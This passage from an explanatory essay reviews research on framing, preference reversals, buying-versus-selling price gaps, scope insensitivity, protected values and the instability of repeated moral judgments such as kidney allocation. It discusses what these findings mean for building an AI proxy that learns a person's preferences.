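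A broader form of Mandel's objection is that a speaker's choice of words carries information. Kühberger describes research by Sher and McKenzie, who argue that people tend to mention a quantity when it is higher than expected. For example, they tend to call a cup "half full" if it was empty a moment ago. If Dana's doctor quotes the survival rate, Dana might reasonably infer that the doctor thinks the odds are good. In that case, her two answers about surgery are responses to different messages that contain the same statistics.

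### Learning the odds from experience

All these experiments state the probabilities, but outside the laboratory Dana learns about many risks from what happens to her and to people she knows. Psychologists imitate this by letting people draw repeatedly from an unlabelled gamble before they decide whether to play it. Some familiar patterns of risk attitude then reverse. People tend to give too much weight to a small probability when they read about it, but when they have only sampled the gamble, they often act as though a rare outcome hardly matters. This difference is called the description-experience gap.

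Part of the difference between choices from description and choices from experience comes from luck in small samples. If Dana has a 5 percent chance of a claim each year, her chance of going ten years without one is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. After ten quiet years, she may well think the risk is lower than 5 percent and decide that insurance isn't worth buying. Her estimate of the risk would have changed, but her risk preference might be the same. So a switch from description to experience is strictly a change of framing only if people end up with the same beliefs about the odds.

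Experiments with animals suggest that experience can also set a reference point. Kühberger describes a study by Marsh and Kacelnik, who trained starlings to expect either one food pellet or seven. The birds then chose between a key that always gave four pellets and one that gave two or six with equal probability. Every outcome was a gain for birds used to one pellet and a loss for birds used to seven. The birds showed a framing effect much like the human one. Misreading "200" as "at least 200" can't explain the effect in starlings, so reference points probably have some effect apart from language. But training changes what a bird expects, which is a bigger intervention than rewording a question.

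### Attitudes to risk, or difficulty with sums?

A person who turns down a good gamble may dislike risk or may have trouble working out what the gamble is worth. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tried to separate these explanations by removing the risk. Participants stated what they would pay for lotteries, such as a 10 percent chance of $25, and for "mirrors" of those lotteries, such as 10 percent of $25 for certain. This mirror always pays $2.50, so attitudes to risk can't affect its value.

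On average, people valued the mirrors much as they valued the lotteries. They overvalued mirrors with small percentages, undervalued those with large ones, and showed apparent loss aversion where nobody could lose anything. People who made larger errors with mirrors also showed the same patterns more strongly with lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of what economists attribute to risk preference comes from the difficulty of the task.

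Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, attribute the similarity between lotteries and mirrors to a confusing experiment. In their reanalysis, the similarity came from the 75 percent of participants who had made a mistake on the comprehension questions. These participants also chose plainly worse options 5 to 10 times as often as participants in earlier studies. Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, replies that the similarity remains in the mean answers even after these participants are excluded, and disappears only if one also uses the median.

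Both sides can be right about the numbers, because random answers can shift the mean without moving the median. Suppose four people in five value a mirror correctly and the fifth names a random amount between $0 and $25. For 10 percent of $25, the median answer is the correct $2.50, but the mean is $4.50, because there is far more room to err upwards than downwards. For 90 percent of $25, the median is the correct $22.50, but the mean is $20.50. The means make it look as though people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, even though most people make no mistake. We therefore can't tell from the mean alone whether most people misjudge the values or a few are guessing. The example is invented, so it doesn't show that Oprea's careful participants were guessing.

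Other critics accept Oprea's data but reject the conclusion. They argue that if people distort percentages when there is no risk, they may well distort probabilities in the same way when there is, which is roughly the claim of prospect theory. The mirrors would then explain where the decision weights come from without showing that the weights are unimportant. Researchers also reported in 2026 that different methods of finding mistakes in risky choices identify different choices as mistakes, so researchers can't simply remove the errors and call the rest a person's true risk preference.

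The dispute matters for a proxy because if Dana refuses a gamble only because she got the sum wrong, she might prefer a proxy that gets it right. Asking her to value a few mirrors would help show whether that is why she refuses.

### What one hypothetical answer can support

The choices in the disease problem are hypothetical. To test framing with real money, researchers can offer one group a choice between $2 for sure and a one-third chance of $6. They give another group $6 and offer a choice between losing $4 for sure and a two-thirds chance of losing it all. In an experiment by Kühberger and colleagues that compared real with hypothetical payments, the usual framing effect appeared with larger amounts but not with small ones, where people preferred to gamble. So the effect isn't confined to hypothetical choices, but a result at one level of stakes may not hold at another.

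The disease problem also offers a choice between a sure thing and an all-or-nothing risk. According to *Framing Effects in Choices With Somewhat Risky Options*, both seem rare in real life. Even during a real epidemic, answers to the problem predicted little about people's behaviour. Rachev and colleagues found that people who chose the safe programme were no more likely than others to say they had done everything they could to limit the spread of the coronavirus. One choice and one self-rating are noisy measures, but with 88,181 people even a weak link should have been visible.

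Wording also affects how a person's answer compares with other people's. If willingness to gamble follows a bell curve, a d of 0.6 means that an average person who reads the loss wording is more willing to gamble than about 73 in 100 people who read the gain wording. A developer who compared Dana's answer to one version with other people's answers to the other could wrongly conclude that she is unusually bold or careful. Giving everyone the same version solves this problem for ranking people, but not for building a proxy that will later be used on choices with either wording.

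The developer could correct for the average effect of wording by testing other people, but would need Dana's own answers to many pairs of questions to see how much wording changes her choices. Even then, someone would have to decide what the proxy should do when her answers conflict. If she read the two versions as saying different things, the proxy should find out which reading fits the facts. If the wording shifted her reference point, more facts about the disease or the surgery won't resolve the conflict, and the developer may have to show her both versions and ask which answer she stands by.

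## Experiments on how people trade one value for another

When a doctor rewords the odds, a patient may suspect that the facts have changed. Experimenters can avoid this by describing the options the same way each time and changing only how they ask people to respond. For example, one group might choose between two options while another puts a price on each. If people trade one value for another at a fixed rate, both methods should give the same rate, but they often don't.

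### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 students which bet they would rather play in pairs like this one:

- a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1
- a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2

The two bets have almost the same expected value, $3.95 for the likely win and $3.94 for the long shot. About an hour later, the students imagined that they owned a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. A student who preferred the likely win should have asked more for that ticket. But most of the time, students who had chosen the likely win asked more for the long shot, a pattern called preference reversal.

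Two further experiments used buying prices and real gambling. The table shows how often people's prices contradicted their choices.

| Experiment | Chose the likely win but priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot but priced the likely win higher |
|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary bets, 173 students | 83% | 6% |
| Buying prices, imaginary bets, 66 students | 51% | 27% |
| Selling prices, bets played for money, 14 students | 56% | 11% |

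Carelessness would not explain why one kind of contradiction is so much more common than the other. The students in the first experiment also rated how strongly they preferred their chosen bet, and those who later contradicted themselves reported preferences just as strong as the rest did.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually by too little. A choice between two bets doesn't have that starting point, so the odds and the possible losses count for more. In the first experiment, selling prices for the long shots averaged $3.56 above expected value, while those for the likely wins averaged 7 cents below it. The second experiment, which used 49 pairs of bets, also supports this explanation. People more often priced the long shot higher when its prize was larger relative to the other bet's (a correlation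 of 0.55), but the size of the prize had no effect on which bet they chose. The size of the possible loss strongly affected their choices but not their prices.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott expected preference reversals to disappear once people had money at stake. Their paper, *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), reports experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". But people who had chosen the likely win priced the long shot higher 70 percent of the time with real payments, compared with 56 percent without. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* also reports reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

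If a developer estimated Dana's risk aversion from selling prices like these, Dana would appear to seek risk, because she would be asking more for long shots than they pay on average. Her choices between the same bets could make her appear cautious.

### The prominence effect

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic found a similar conflict in decisions about saving lives. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), they told people that about 600 people died in traffic accidents in Israel each year and described two safety programmes. One would cut deaths to 500 a year at a cost of $55 million, and the other would cut them to 570 for $12 million. Two thirds of the people who had to choose picked the more expensive programme. It would save 70 more lives for an extra $43 million, so they were willing to spend at least $614,000 per additional life saved.

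Other people saw the same programmes with one number missing, and filled in the number that would make the two equally good. Suppose Dana has to fill in the cost of the programme that cuts deaths to 500, and writes $40 million. Her answer implies that she would pay an extra $28 million to save 70 lives, or $400,000 per life. At its real cost of $55 million, the programme would be too expensive for her. About 4 percent of the answers implied a preference for the more expensive programme, but 67 percent of people picked it when they chose between the two directly.

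Tversky and colleagues call this the prominence effect. Most people think lives matter more than money, and when they choose, they tend to take the option that is better on the more important attribute. That choice is also easy to defend. When they fill in a missing number instead, they have to work out how much money a life is worth, and they then give money more weight.

In their theory, people weight the attributes differently depending on how they are asked. The ratings and prices that Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) collected for gambles didn't fit this theory. The results suggest that people instead use different rules to combine the same information. People sometimes seemed to add a gamble's probability and prize when they rated its attractiveness, but to multiply them when they priced it. The underlying scales for probability and utility could be the same in both cases. If that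 is generally true, a developer who knew the rule for each method could convert Dana's answers from one to the other. But the rules also changed with the range of outcomes, so the developer would need to know that range as well as the method.

### Buying and selling prices

Owning something also changes its price. In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, the median seller wanted $7.12 for a coffee mug and the median buyer offered $2.87, as Charles-Cadogan (2026) recounts in *Reference Dependence and the Structure of the WTA/WTP Gap*. Economists call the seller's minimum "willingness to accept", the buyer's maximum "willingness to pay", and the gap between them the endowment effect. (Language models may not share it: in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), the models tested set lower prices as sellers than as buyers.)

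Tuncel and Hammitt (2014), in *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity*, combined studies of many kinds of goods and found that selling prices averaged 3.28 times buying prices, and 6.23 times for environmental goods. Rotteveel, Lambooij and colleagues (2020), in *Valuing Healthcare Goods and Services*, used individual answers from six healthcare studies in a meta-analysis and estimated a ratio of 1.86 (95 percent confidence interval 1.52 to 2.28). They had to leave out anyone who gave a price of zero, including 299 people who would pay nothing for a service but wanted money to give it up. Some of these people may have been protesting against the question, but if their answers were sincere, the true gap is larger.

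The usual explanation is loss aversion. Suppose the mug is worth G dollars to someone as a gain, and losses weigh λ times as much as gains. Sellers lose a mug and gain money, so they ask for λ × G. Buyers gain a mug and lose money, so they offer G / λ. The selling price is therefore λ² times the buying price. If buyers and sellers are otherwise alike, the mug prices fit G at about $4.50 and λ at about 1.6. But the healthcare ratio would need λ to be about 1.4, and the environmental ratio about 2.5, so a single level of loss aversion can't explain both.

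If loss aversion causes the gap between people's buying and selling prices, people who are more loss averse in gambles should also have larger gaps. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, tested this by having 4,000 American adults name buying and selling prices for two lottery tickets, with real money at stake. The researchers found little sign of a link, even with three measures of loss aversion and after correcting for measurement error. Other researchers have found a link among students and in a German sample, and Chapman and colleagues saw hints of one among the 5 to 10 percent of their participants who scored highest on an intelligence test.

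They also found that the two prices were either unrelated or slightly negatively related. Knowing that Amir would ask more than Dana to sell a ticket is almost no help in predicting which of them would pay more to buy it. Noise doesn't explain this, because each price correlated strongly with other measures of risk preference, at up to 0.66. But each price correlated with a different set of measures, and the two sets hardly correlated with each other.

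One theory that fits is that people are unsure what a thing is worth and set prices cautiously. If Dana thinks a ticket could be worth anything from $3 to $7, she won't sell it for less than $7 or pay more than $3 for it. Bargaining habits could also produce a gap between selling and buying prices, since people usually get a better deal by asking high and offering low.

### Ten times as many lives

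A fixed exchange rate should also hold roughly when the quantity changes. *Estimating a constant WTP for a QALY* sets out two versions of this requirement for willingness to pay (WTP) for better health. (A QALY, or quality-adjusted life year, is a year of life weighted by how good the person's health is.) The weaker version is that people pay more for a larger improvement. The stronger version is that, for small improvements, payment is roughly proportional to size, so people pay about ten times as much for ten times the benefit.

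*Beyond ordinal scales* describes a well-known survey by Desvousges and colleagues in which people barely met even the weaker requirement. The survey asked what they would pay to prevent the deaths of 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migratory birds, and the average answers were about $80, $78 and $88. That is about 4 cents per bird for the smallest number and less than a twentieth of a cent for the largest. Researchers call this scope insensitivity, though they disagree about how common it is.

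People offer more to save more lives, but their offers don't rise in proportion to the number of lives. *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk* reports hypothetical offers from 25 people to save lives in their home country.

| Lives saved | Average offer per life | Average total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £13,175 | £13,175 |
| 5 | £2,972 | £14,860 |
| 32 | £721 | about £23,100 |

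The offer per life fell to about £7 for groups of more than 10,000, but people could offer at most £100,000 in total, so it could not have exceeded £10. The cap affects the results in the table much less, because only two or three people reached it for any of these numbers.

A limited budget can explain some of this, since someone who would spend all their savings to save one life can't offer twice as much to save two. But it can't explain the answers about the birds, because a person who can afford $80 can usually afford $160. Those answers look more like donations, where people decide how much to give and pay little attention to how much it buys.

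Emotion may also affect these trade-offs. *Frozen by stress* describes research by Hsee and Rottenstreich in which people who saw pandas presented in an emotional way would donate about as much for one panda as for four. When the presentation was plainer, the number of pandas made more difference. The amount people would give per panda therefore depended on both the number of pandas and how they were presented.

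### What people pay for safety

Governments need an exchange rate between money and lives to decide which roads to improve and which pollutants to limit. Economists usually express it as the value of a statistical life. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This figure measures what people would pay for small reductions in risk, not what any of them would accept to die.

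Economists use surveys, or the extra pay that workers receive for dangerous jobs, to estimate the rate at which people trade money for a lower risk of death, and the two methods give different results. *An empirical Bayes approach to combining and comparing estimates of the value of a statistical life* (Kochi, Hubbell and Kramer, 2006) pooled 197 estimates from 40 studies. The average was about $9.6 million in labour-market studies and $2.8 million in surveys.

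Scope insensitivity could explain part of the difference. If Dana would pay $100 to lower her risk by 1 in 100,000 but only $150 to lower it by 5 in 100,000, her first answer implies a value of $10 million per statistical life and her second implies $3 million. A survey's result then depends on the size of the risk reduction in the question. Labour-market estimates have other problems. People who mind danger least may take the most dangerous jobs, workers may misjudge how dangerous a job is, and dangerous jobs are often unpleasant in other ways that also raise their pay.

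The gap between buying and selling prices may not help explain why survey and wage estimates differ, even though surveys ask what people would pay for safety and wages reflect what they accept for giving it up. In *Willingness to Accept Equals Willingness to Pay for Labor Market Estimates*, Kniesner, Viscusi and Ziliak (2014) followed workers who changed jobs and found no significant difference between the pay that some gained by taking on more risk and the pay that others gave up for less. The endowment effect, which is large in experiments, may therefore be small or absent when people change jobs.

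The rate also varies with the cause of death. *Valuing risks of death from terrorism and natural disasters* (Viscusi, 2009) reports a survey in which Americans valued preventing a death from terrorism about as highly as preventing a traffic death, and almost twice as highly as preventing a death from a natural disaster. These differences aren't necessarily mistakes. Dana might care about who is to blame, or think that people who build houses on a flood plain have accepted the risk. But a proxy that learned from what she would spend on road safety could value preventing a flood death almost twice as highly as she does.

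### Values people refuse to trade

Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, studied "protected" values, which people say they would not trade for anything, such as the survival of a species or an ancient forest. People who hold a protected value often say that the amount of damage doesn't matter, so destroying a small part of the forest is as wrong as destroying a large part. Many also get angry at the suggestion of a trade.

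Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, found that people can object to someone even considering a trade. Participants read about a hospital administrator who had to decide whether to pay for a boy's liver transplant or spend the $1 million on other hospital needs. The researchers call this a taboo trade-off, because it sets a sacred value against money. Even when the administrator saved the boy, participants thought worse of him if he had deliberated for a long time than if he had decided quickly. When he had to choose between two sick children, which they call a tragic trade-off, participants thought better of him for deliberating longer.

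A choice between money and a life can often also be described as a choice between lives, since a hospital could use $1 million to treat other patients. Opposition to a trade can weaken when people see what the money would do. In one of Tetlock's studies, people who objected to a market in human organs were told that it was the only way to save some patients, that poor buyers would get help, and that poor people who might sell in desperation would be protected. About 40 percent of the objectors softened their opposition. This is not a pure framing effect, because they also learned new facts about the market.

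Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, more directly challenged refusals to trade one value for another by asking people who called a value absolute to think of cases in which the benefits might be great enough to justify violating it. Afterwards, people were less likely to treat the value as absolute. They were also more willing to accept a trade if the harm was small or unlikely and the benefit was large.

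These results suggest that many refusals express how much people care, and that people haven't thought through what "never" would commit them to. If Dana really put no limit on the value of a forest, she would have to give up everything else she cares about to reduce the risk of a fire there by one in a billion. But participants lose nothing by agreeing to a far-fetched exception in a survey, and some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. A proxy that took Dana's refusal literally would let trivial risks to the forest override all her other concerns. If it assigned the forest an ordinary price instead, it might make a deal she would find disgraceful.

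### Constructed or discovered?

Psychologists and economists draw different conclusions from these experiments. Slovic (1995) argues in *The Construction of Preference* that people often have no ready-made exchange rate between values, so they work one out when asked, and the question affects the result. Tversky also favoured this view, and thought the main evidence for it was perhaps that people's choices depend on the method of asking.

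Plott (1996) defends his discovered preference hypothesis. He accepts that people respond impulsively and inconsistently to unfamiliar tasks. He argues that with practice, feedback and good reasons to care about the outcome, they find out what they want, and their choices come to reflect settled preferences. On this view, most of the experiments test people before they have found out what they want.

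Incentives alone do not prevent reversals, since Plott's own experiments with Grether found them when people played for real money. Practice has helped more. Tuncel and Hammitt found smaller gaps between buying and selling prices when people had experience of valuing the good, either in real markets or through repeated trials. Experienced traders in some markets show little or no gap. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, compared individual decisions with markets and varied incentives, repetition and feedback. They made reversals less common, as Collins and James (2015) note. In some experiments with repetition and feedback, the remaining reversals went in both directions about equally often, as ordinary mistakes would.

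But people could also become more consistent by learning what others pay. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003), in *Do Anomalies Disappear in Repeated Markets?*, ran repeated auctions to separate the two explanations. If people were discovering their own values, earlier prices shouldn't have affected their later bids, because the best strategy was to bid exactly what the item was worth to them. The gap between buying and selling prices shrank, but bids also moved towards the prices people had seen. At least some of the consistency therefore came from following market prices, and a different price might have led the same people to a different value.

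The hypothesis is also hard to test where the stakes are highest. Few people get to practise choosing between keeping their voice and living longer, and nobody gets feedback on their decision not to sell a forest. Even people who are repeatedly asked the same question about who should receive a kidney don't always give the same answer.

Chapman, Dean and colleagues' earlier paper, *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept are Probably Less Correlated*, found that Americans' buying and selling prices for lottery tickets were each relatively stable over time, even though the two were nearly unrelated to each other. These results don't fit a simple version of either view. If each person had one settled value for a ticket, people who asked more as sellers should also have paid more as buyers, and if people made up a new value every time, neither price should have lasted. People seem to have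 lasting habits for answering each kind of question, and the habits differ. A developer who wants a proxy to buy and sell on Dana's behalf should therefore ask her for both prices, because asking for the same one twice would mostly repeat information the developer already had.

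## Asking people the same moral question again

A person's buying and selling prices can differ because they are answers to two different questions. Researchers can rule out this explanation by asking the same question, with the same facts and the same kind of answer, on several days. Several teams have done this with moral choices about who should live.

### Two patients and one kidney

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. They recruited 30 people online for one study and 82 for another, and invited them to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients. Most pairs were new, but six came back every time, and in the larger study they appeared twice per session. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and their details so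 that people would be less likely to notice the repeats. This is one of the repeated pairs from the larger study:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly working hours after the transplant | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | Underweight | Obese |

Participants were almost evenly divided, giving the kidney to Patient A 53 percent of the time, and many changed their own answers between sessions. Response stability is the share of times a person gives their usual answer to a repeated question. Someone who picks Patient A in 8 of 10 sessions has a response stability of 0.8, and the lowest possible score is 0.5. The average for this pair of patients was 0.86.

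The other two contested pairs in the larger study had average stability of 0.86 and 0.88, and the one pair that clearly divided people in the smaller study had 0.90. This means people departed from their usual answer about 10 to 14 percent of the time on these pairs (the paper's summary gives a range of 10 to 18 percent). On the easy pairs, where nearly everyone favoured the same patient, stability was about 0.99. On the contested pairs, individuals ranged from never changing their answer to splitting their answers evenly. Only 5 of the 52 people analysed in the larger study gave the same answer every time to all six pairs.

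Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason. In the larger study, people had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2 percent of the time. They also took longer over their unusual answers than their usual ones (13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 for the pair in the table). The number of details to compare doesn't explain it either, because one of the easy pairs also differed in all five details.

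How close the two patients were in the person's own estimation mattered more. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each detail, using a model in which the patient with the higher weighted score is more likely to get the kidney. Suppose each extra year of life adds 0.1 to a patient's score for Dana, and each year of waiting adds 0.2. Patient A would gain 10 more years of life than Patient B, but B has waited 4 years longer. A leads by 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2, so under the model the chance that Dana chooses A is 1 / (1 + e^−0.2), or 55 percent. If A would gain 20 more years instead of 10, the lead is 1.2 and the chance is 77 percent.

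In this example, Dana always treats one year of waiting as equal to two years of life, yet she constantly contradicts herself on the first pair. A developer who wants to learn her exchange rate can't avoid such pairs, because a wide range of rates would produce the same answers to the easy ones. As Boerstler and colleagues point out, people are least consistent on the most informative questions.

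These results come from small groups. Only 19 of the 30 recruits in one group and 52 of the 82 in the other answered at least half of the questions, and the researchers left out the rest. People who keep answering for two weeks may be more careful than those who drop out, so the general public's answers could be less stable than these figures suggest.

### Has the person's rule changed?

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by many of the same researchers, looked for changes in how people decide as well as in their individual answers. It described each patient with eight details, including alcohol use, violent crimes and the chance that the body would reject the kidney. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions and 132 in all five. The sessions were about two days apart on average.

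On the six repeated pairs, people departed from their usual answer between 6 and 20 percent of the time on average, and least often when seven of the eight details favoured the same patient. As in the earlier study, people were less stable on pairs that were close calls for them. People who drew on many details were also less stable, and those who took longer to answer were modestly less stable.

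To look for changes in people's decision rules, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's 60 answers from each session. They then had the models choose between patients in 10,000 random pairs. Model stability measures how often two of these models agree, after allowing for chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If Dana's Monday and Wednesday models agree on 85 percent of pairs and would agree on 50 percent by chance, her model stability is (0.85 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.7.

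Low agreement between models fitted to a person's answers in different sessions doesn't prove that her rule has changed, because a model fitted to 60 answers is imprecise. To check how much this matters, Boerstler and colleagues simulated participants who each followed one fixed rule. Models fitted to different sessions of the same simulated participant agreed on 89 percent of pairs, compared with 80 percent for real people. The researchers take the difference as evidence that people change their rules between sessions. But the simulated participants never made mistakes, and mistakes alone would reduce the agreement between sessions.

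Models of different people agreed on 73 percent of pairs, so people seemed to resemble their past selves only slightly more than they resembled strangers. This comparison somewhat understates their consistency, because the models used to compare strangers were fitted to all of each person's sessions and were therefore more precise than models of a single session.

The larger study has better evidence of real change, because models from sessions further apart in time agreed less, which noise alone wouldn't explain. But the correlation between time apart and agreement was weak (−0.12), and the five sessions spanned only about eight days on average.

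Keswani and colleagues also tested how well AI models could predict each person's choices. They divided people at the midpoint of each kind of stability, which put 147 in the stable half on both measures and 153 in the unstable half on both. Small neural networks, each trained on one person's answers, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the second group than for the first. The gap was 5 points for GPT-2, an early language model that they fine-tuned on everyone's answers together, but GPT-2 made more errors than the individual networks for every group.

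Some of this gap is unavoidable, since people who contradict themselves are harder to predict. But the errors for the doubly unstable group also grew as the predictions moved further from the session used for training, which suggests that some people's preferences were drifting. The growth was clear for three of the four training sessions.

### The ceiling on prediction

Dana's inconsistency limits how accurate any proxy can look. Suppose she gives her usual answer to a contested question 86 percent of the time, and the exceptions are unpredictable. A proxy that always gives her usual answer will match her 86 percent of the time, and no fixed answer can do better.

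Two of Dana's own answers agree even less often, about 76 percent of the time. Both are her usual answer with probability 0.86 × 0.86, or about 0.74, and both are the other answer with probability 0.14 × 0.14, or about 0.02. A proxy that copied her inconsistency, by giving the unusual answer at random 14 percent of the time, would behave more like her but would also match her only 76 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for a proxy that always gave her usual answer.

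A proxy that matches 80 percent of Dana's answers to such questions is close to the limit of 86 percent. The limit depends on the questions. For the easy kidney pairs it is about 99 percent, so a proxy could score very well on a test full of them without learning how Dana trades waiting time against years of life.

The 76 percent figure applies to a person whose stability is exactly 0.86. In the larger of the first two studies, people's stability varied enough around that average that, across the group, two answers from the same person would agree about 80 percent of the time.

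Response stability also overstates people's consistency when they answer only a few times. Someone who flips a coin for each of six answers will usually give one answer more often than the other by luck, so their stability will average about 0.66 instead of 0.5. People who attended three sessions of the larger study gave only six answers to each repeated pair, so the true ceiling is probably a little lower than their stability scores imply.

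A proxy could exceed the ceiling only if it had information that predicted when Dana would depart from her usual answer, such as how tired she was or whether she had recently changed her mind.

### Repeated sacrificial dilemmas

Philosophers and psychologists often use sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save several people by causing the death of one. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave people six of these dilemmas and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, whether the person in the story should act. About a week later, the same people rated the dilemmas again, with the characters' names changed. The researchers recruited 461 people online, nearly all in the UK, and analysed the answers of the 288 who returned and passed the attention checks.

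The ratings in the two weeks correlated at 0.66, which is higher than for most tasks that measure risk preference. But on the average dilemma, 14 percent of people moved from one side of the scale to the other. This share ranged from 8 percent for the most stable dilemma to 20 percent for the least. Just under half of the participants never switched sides.

This 14 percent isn't directly comparable with the 14 percent for kidneys, because it measures how often two answers conflict, while the kidney figure measures how often people depart from their usual answer. For the kidney pair in the table, two answers from the same person would conflict about 20 percent of the time. However, another 11 percent of the dilemma ratings moved to or from the neutral midpoint, which the kidney studies didn't offer. Some of those people would also have switched sides if forced to choose, so answers to the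 two kinds of question may be about equally unstable.

The strangeness of the dilemmas doesn't seem to be why people's answers change. Rehren (2020) found in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* that people's answers to two general questionnaires about morality were about as stable as their judgments of dilemmas. In five studies of attitudes to 19 topics, Luttrell and Togans (2021) found that attitudes were more stable when people saw them as moral. These findings are compatible because a person can be certain that fairness and saving lives both matter and still waver when choosing between them.

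### Noise, fatigue or reflection

If Dana gives the kidney to Patient A on Monday and to Patient B on Thursday, she may have misread the details, grown tired of the questions or reconsidered what matters. She may also have had no preference to begin with.

Repeating a question within each session can help identify random errors. Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, assume that a person's real preference stays the same during a short session, so they use conflicting answers within a session to estimate how often the person makes such errors. Any additional conflict between sessions is then a sign that the preference changed. Suppose Dana's answers conflict 10 percent of the time within a session and 24 percent of the time between sessions. Her real preference must then have differed in about 17.5 percent of the pairs of sessions, because 0.175 × 0.9 + 0.825 × 0.1 = 0.24. Two of the three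 kidney studies repeated questions within sessions, but their measure of response stability combines conflicts within and between sessions.

Fatigue is harder to separate from learning. In the study with 404 people, those with stable answers relied increasingly on the one detail they considered most important. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people may have been saving effort, or may have worked out what they cared about. The neglected details should matter to them again after a rest or when the stakes are higher if they were saving effort, but not if they had settled on a view.

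Participants who finished all five sessions also rated how much each detail had influenced them. The participants with the most stable answers tended to list details that their choices barely reflected, though the evidence for this is borderline. They may have been taking a shortcut that they wouldn't defend, or listing everything that seemed relevant.

A change that comes from reflection should last, and the person should be able to explain it. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested for both by bringing 241 people back for a third week. People who had switched sides between the first two weeks were more likely than others to switch again. Only 16 percent of participants said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind about any of them, and these people accounted for about a fifth of the switches. This is good evidence that most of the changes weren't reasoned, although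 people don't always know why they changed their minds.

Reflection can also shift answers in a consistent direction, which random mistakes would not do. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes experiments by Ng, Luke and Gawronski in which people who thought about the reasons for their choices gave more weight to moral norms. A proxy fitted to Dana's quick answers might therefore give moral rules less weight than she does when she thinks carefully.

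Some answers don't express a preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines ratings that developers use to train language models. One person rated the same exchange, a user saying hello and the AI greeting them back, 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The researchers looked at 44 cases in which someone had given identical material clearly different scores. They classified 25 as "non-attitudes", meaning the person had no real opinion to report, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. They relied on their own judgment of which material people could have an opinion about, and they chose the cases because the scores conflicted, so the figures don't show how common non-attitudes are.

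### Which answer a proxy should follow

Whether a proxy should follow Dana's most recent answer or her usual one depends on why her answers change. If the changes are random, a proxy that follows her most recent answer will match her next one 76 percent of the time, and one that follows her usual answer will match it 86 percent of the time. But if she has really changed her mind and now gives the opposite answer 86 percent of the time, the proxy that follows her old usual answer will match her only 14 percent of the time, while the one that follows her most recent answer will return to 76 percent after one new answer.

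A developer could also discard the answers of people who contradict themselves, but this can change the overall result. Ghafouri and colleagues studied a data set in which people rated how harmful requests to an AI were. The more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale, and removing the least consistent people reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of requests. The consistent raters weren't necessarily more thoughtful, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

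Another option is to show people their conflicting answers. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, did this with students who had made hypothetical investment choices for retirement. Students revised their choices 46 percent of the time when two conflicted under expected utility theory, but only 1.9 percent of the time when the choices were consistent, so they weren't changing their answers just because someone asked. After a second session two to four weeks later, the share of possible inconsistencies had fallen from 22.4 to 8.4 percent. Some students may still have guessed that the researchers wanted consistency.

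*Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (2023) describes an experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck in which people said whether they wanted to follow certain principles and then made choices that sometimes violated them. When the researchers pointed out the violations, 47 percent changed the choice to fit the principle and 13 percent gave up the principle. A proxy that automatically changed every inconsistent choice to fit the principle would have overruled the second group.

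Dana might also look at both of her kidney answers and say that the patients are equally deserving. Her inconsistency would then be harmless to her, but Boerstler and colleagues note that the patients are not indifferent. If she chooses Patient A 55 percent of the time, a proxy that always gives her more frequent answer would never allocate the kidney to patients like B. A hospital using such a proxy might do better to detect near-ties and settle them by an open lottery, or by a rule that someone is prepared to defend.

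## What knowledge of a domain changes

Most of the people who allocated kidneys in these experiments had probably never thought much about transplants. A transplant surgeon might answer differently because surgeons know more about what happens to patients, and because years of practice may have changed how much weight they give to each consideration. A developer who wants to copy an expert needs to know which reason matters more, because a surgeon's way of weighing risks might also help in deciding about pensions, while beliefs about kidneys would not.

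### A model that separates beliefs from attitudes

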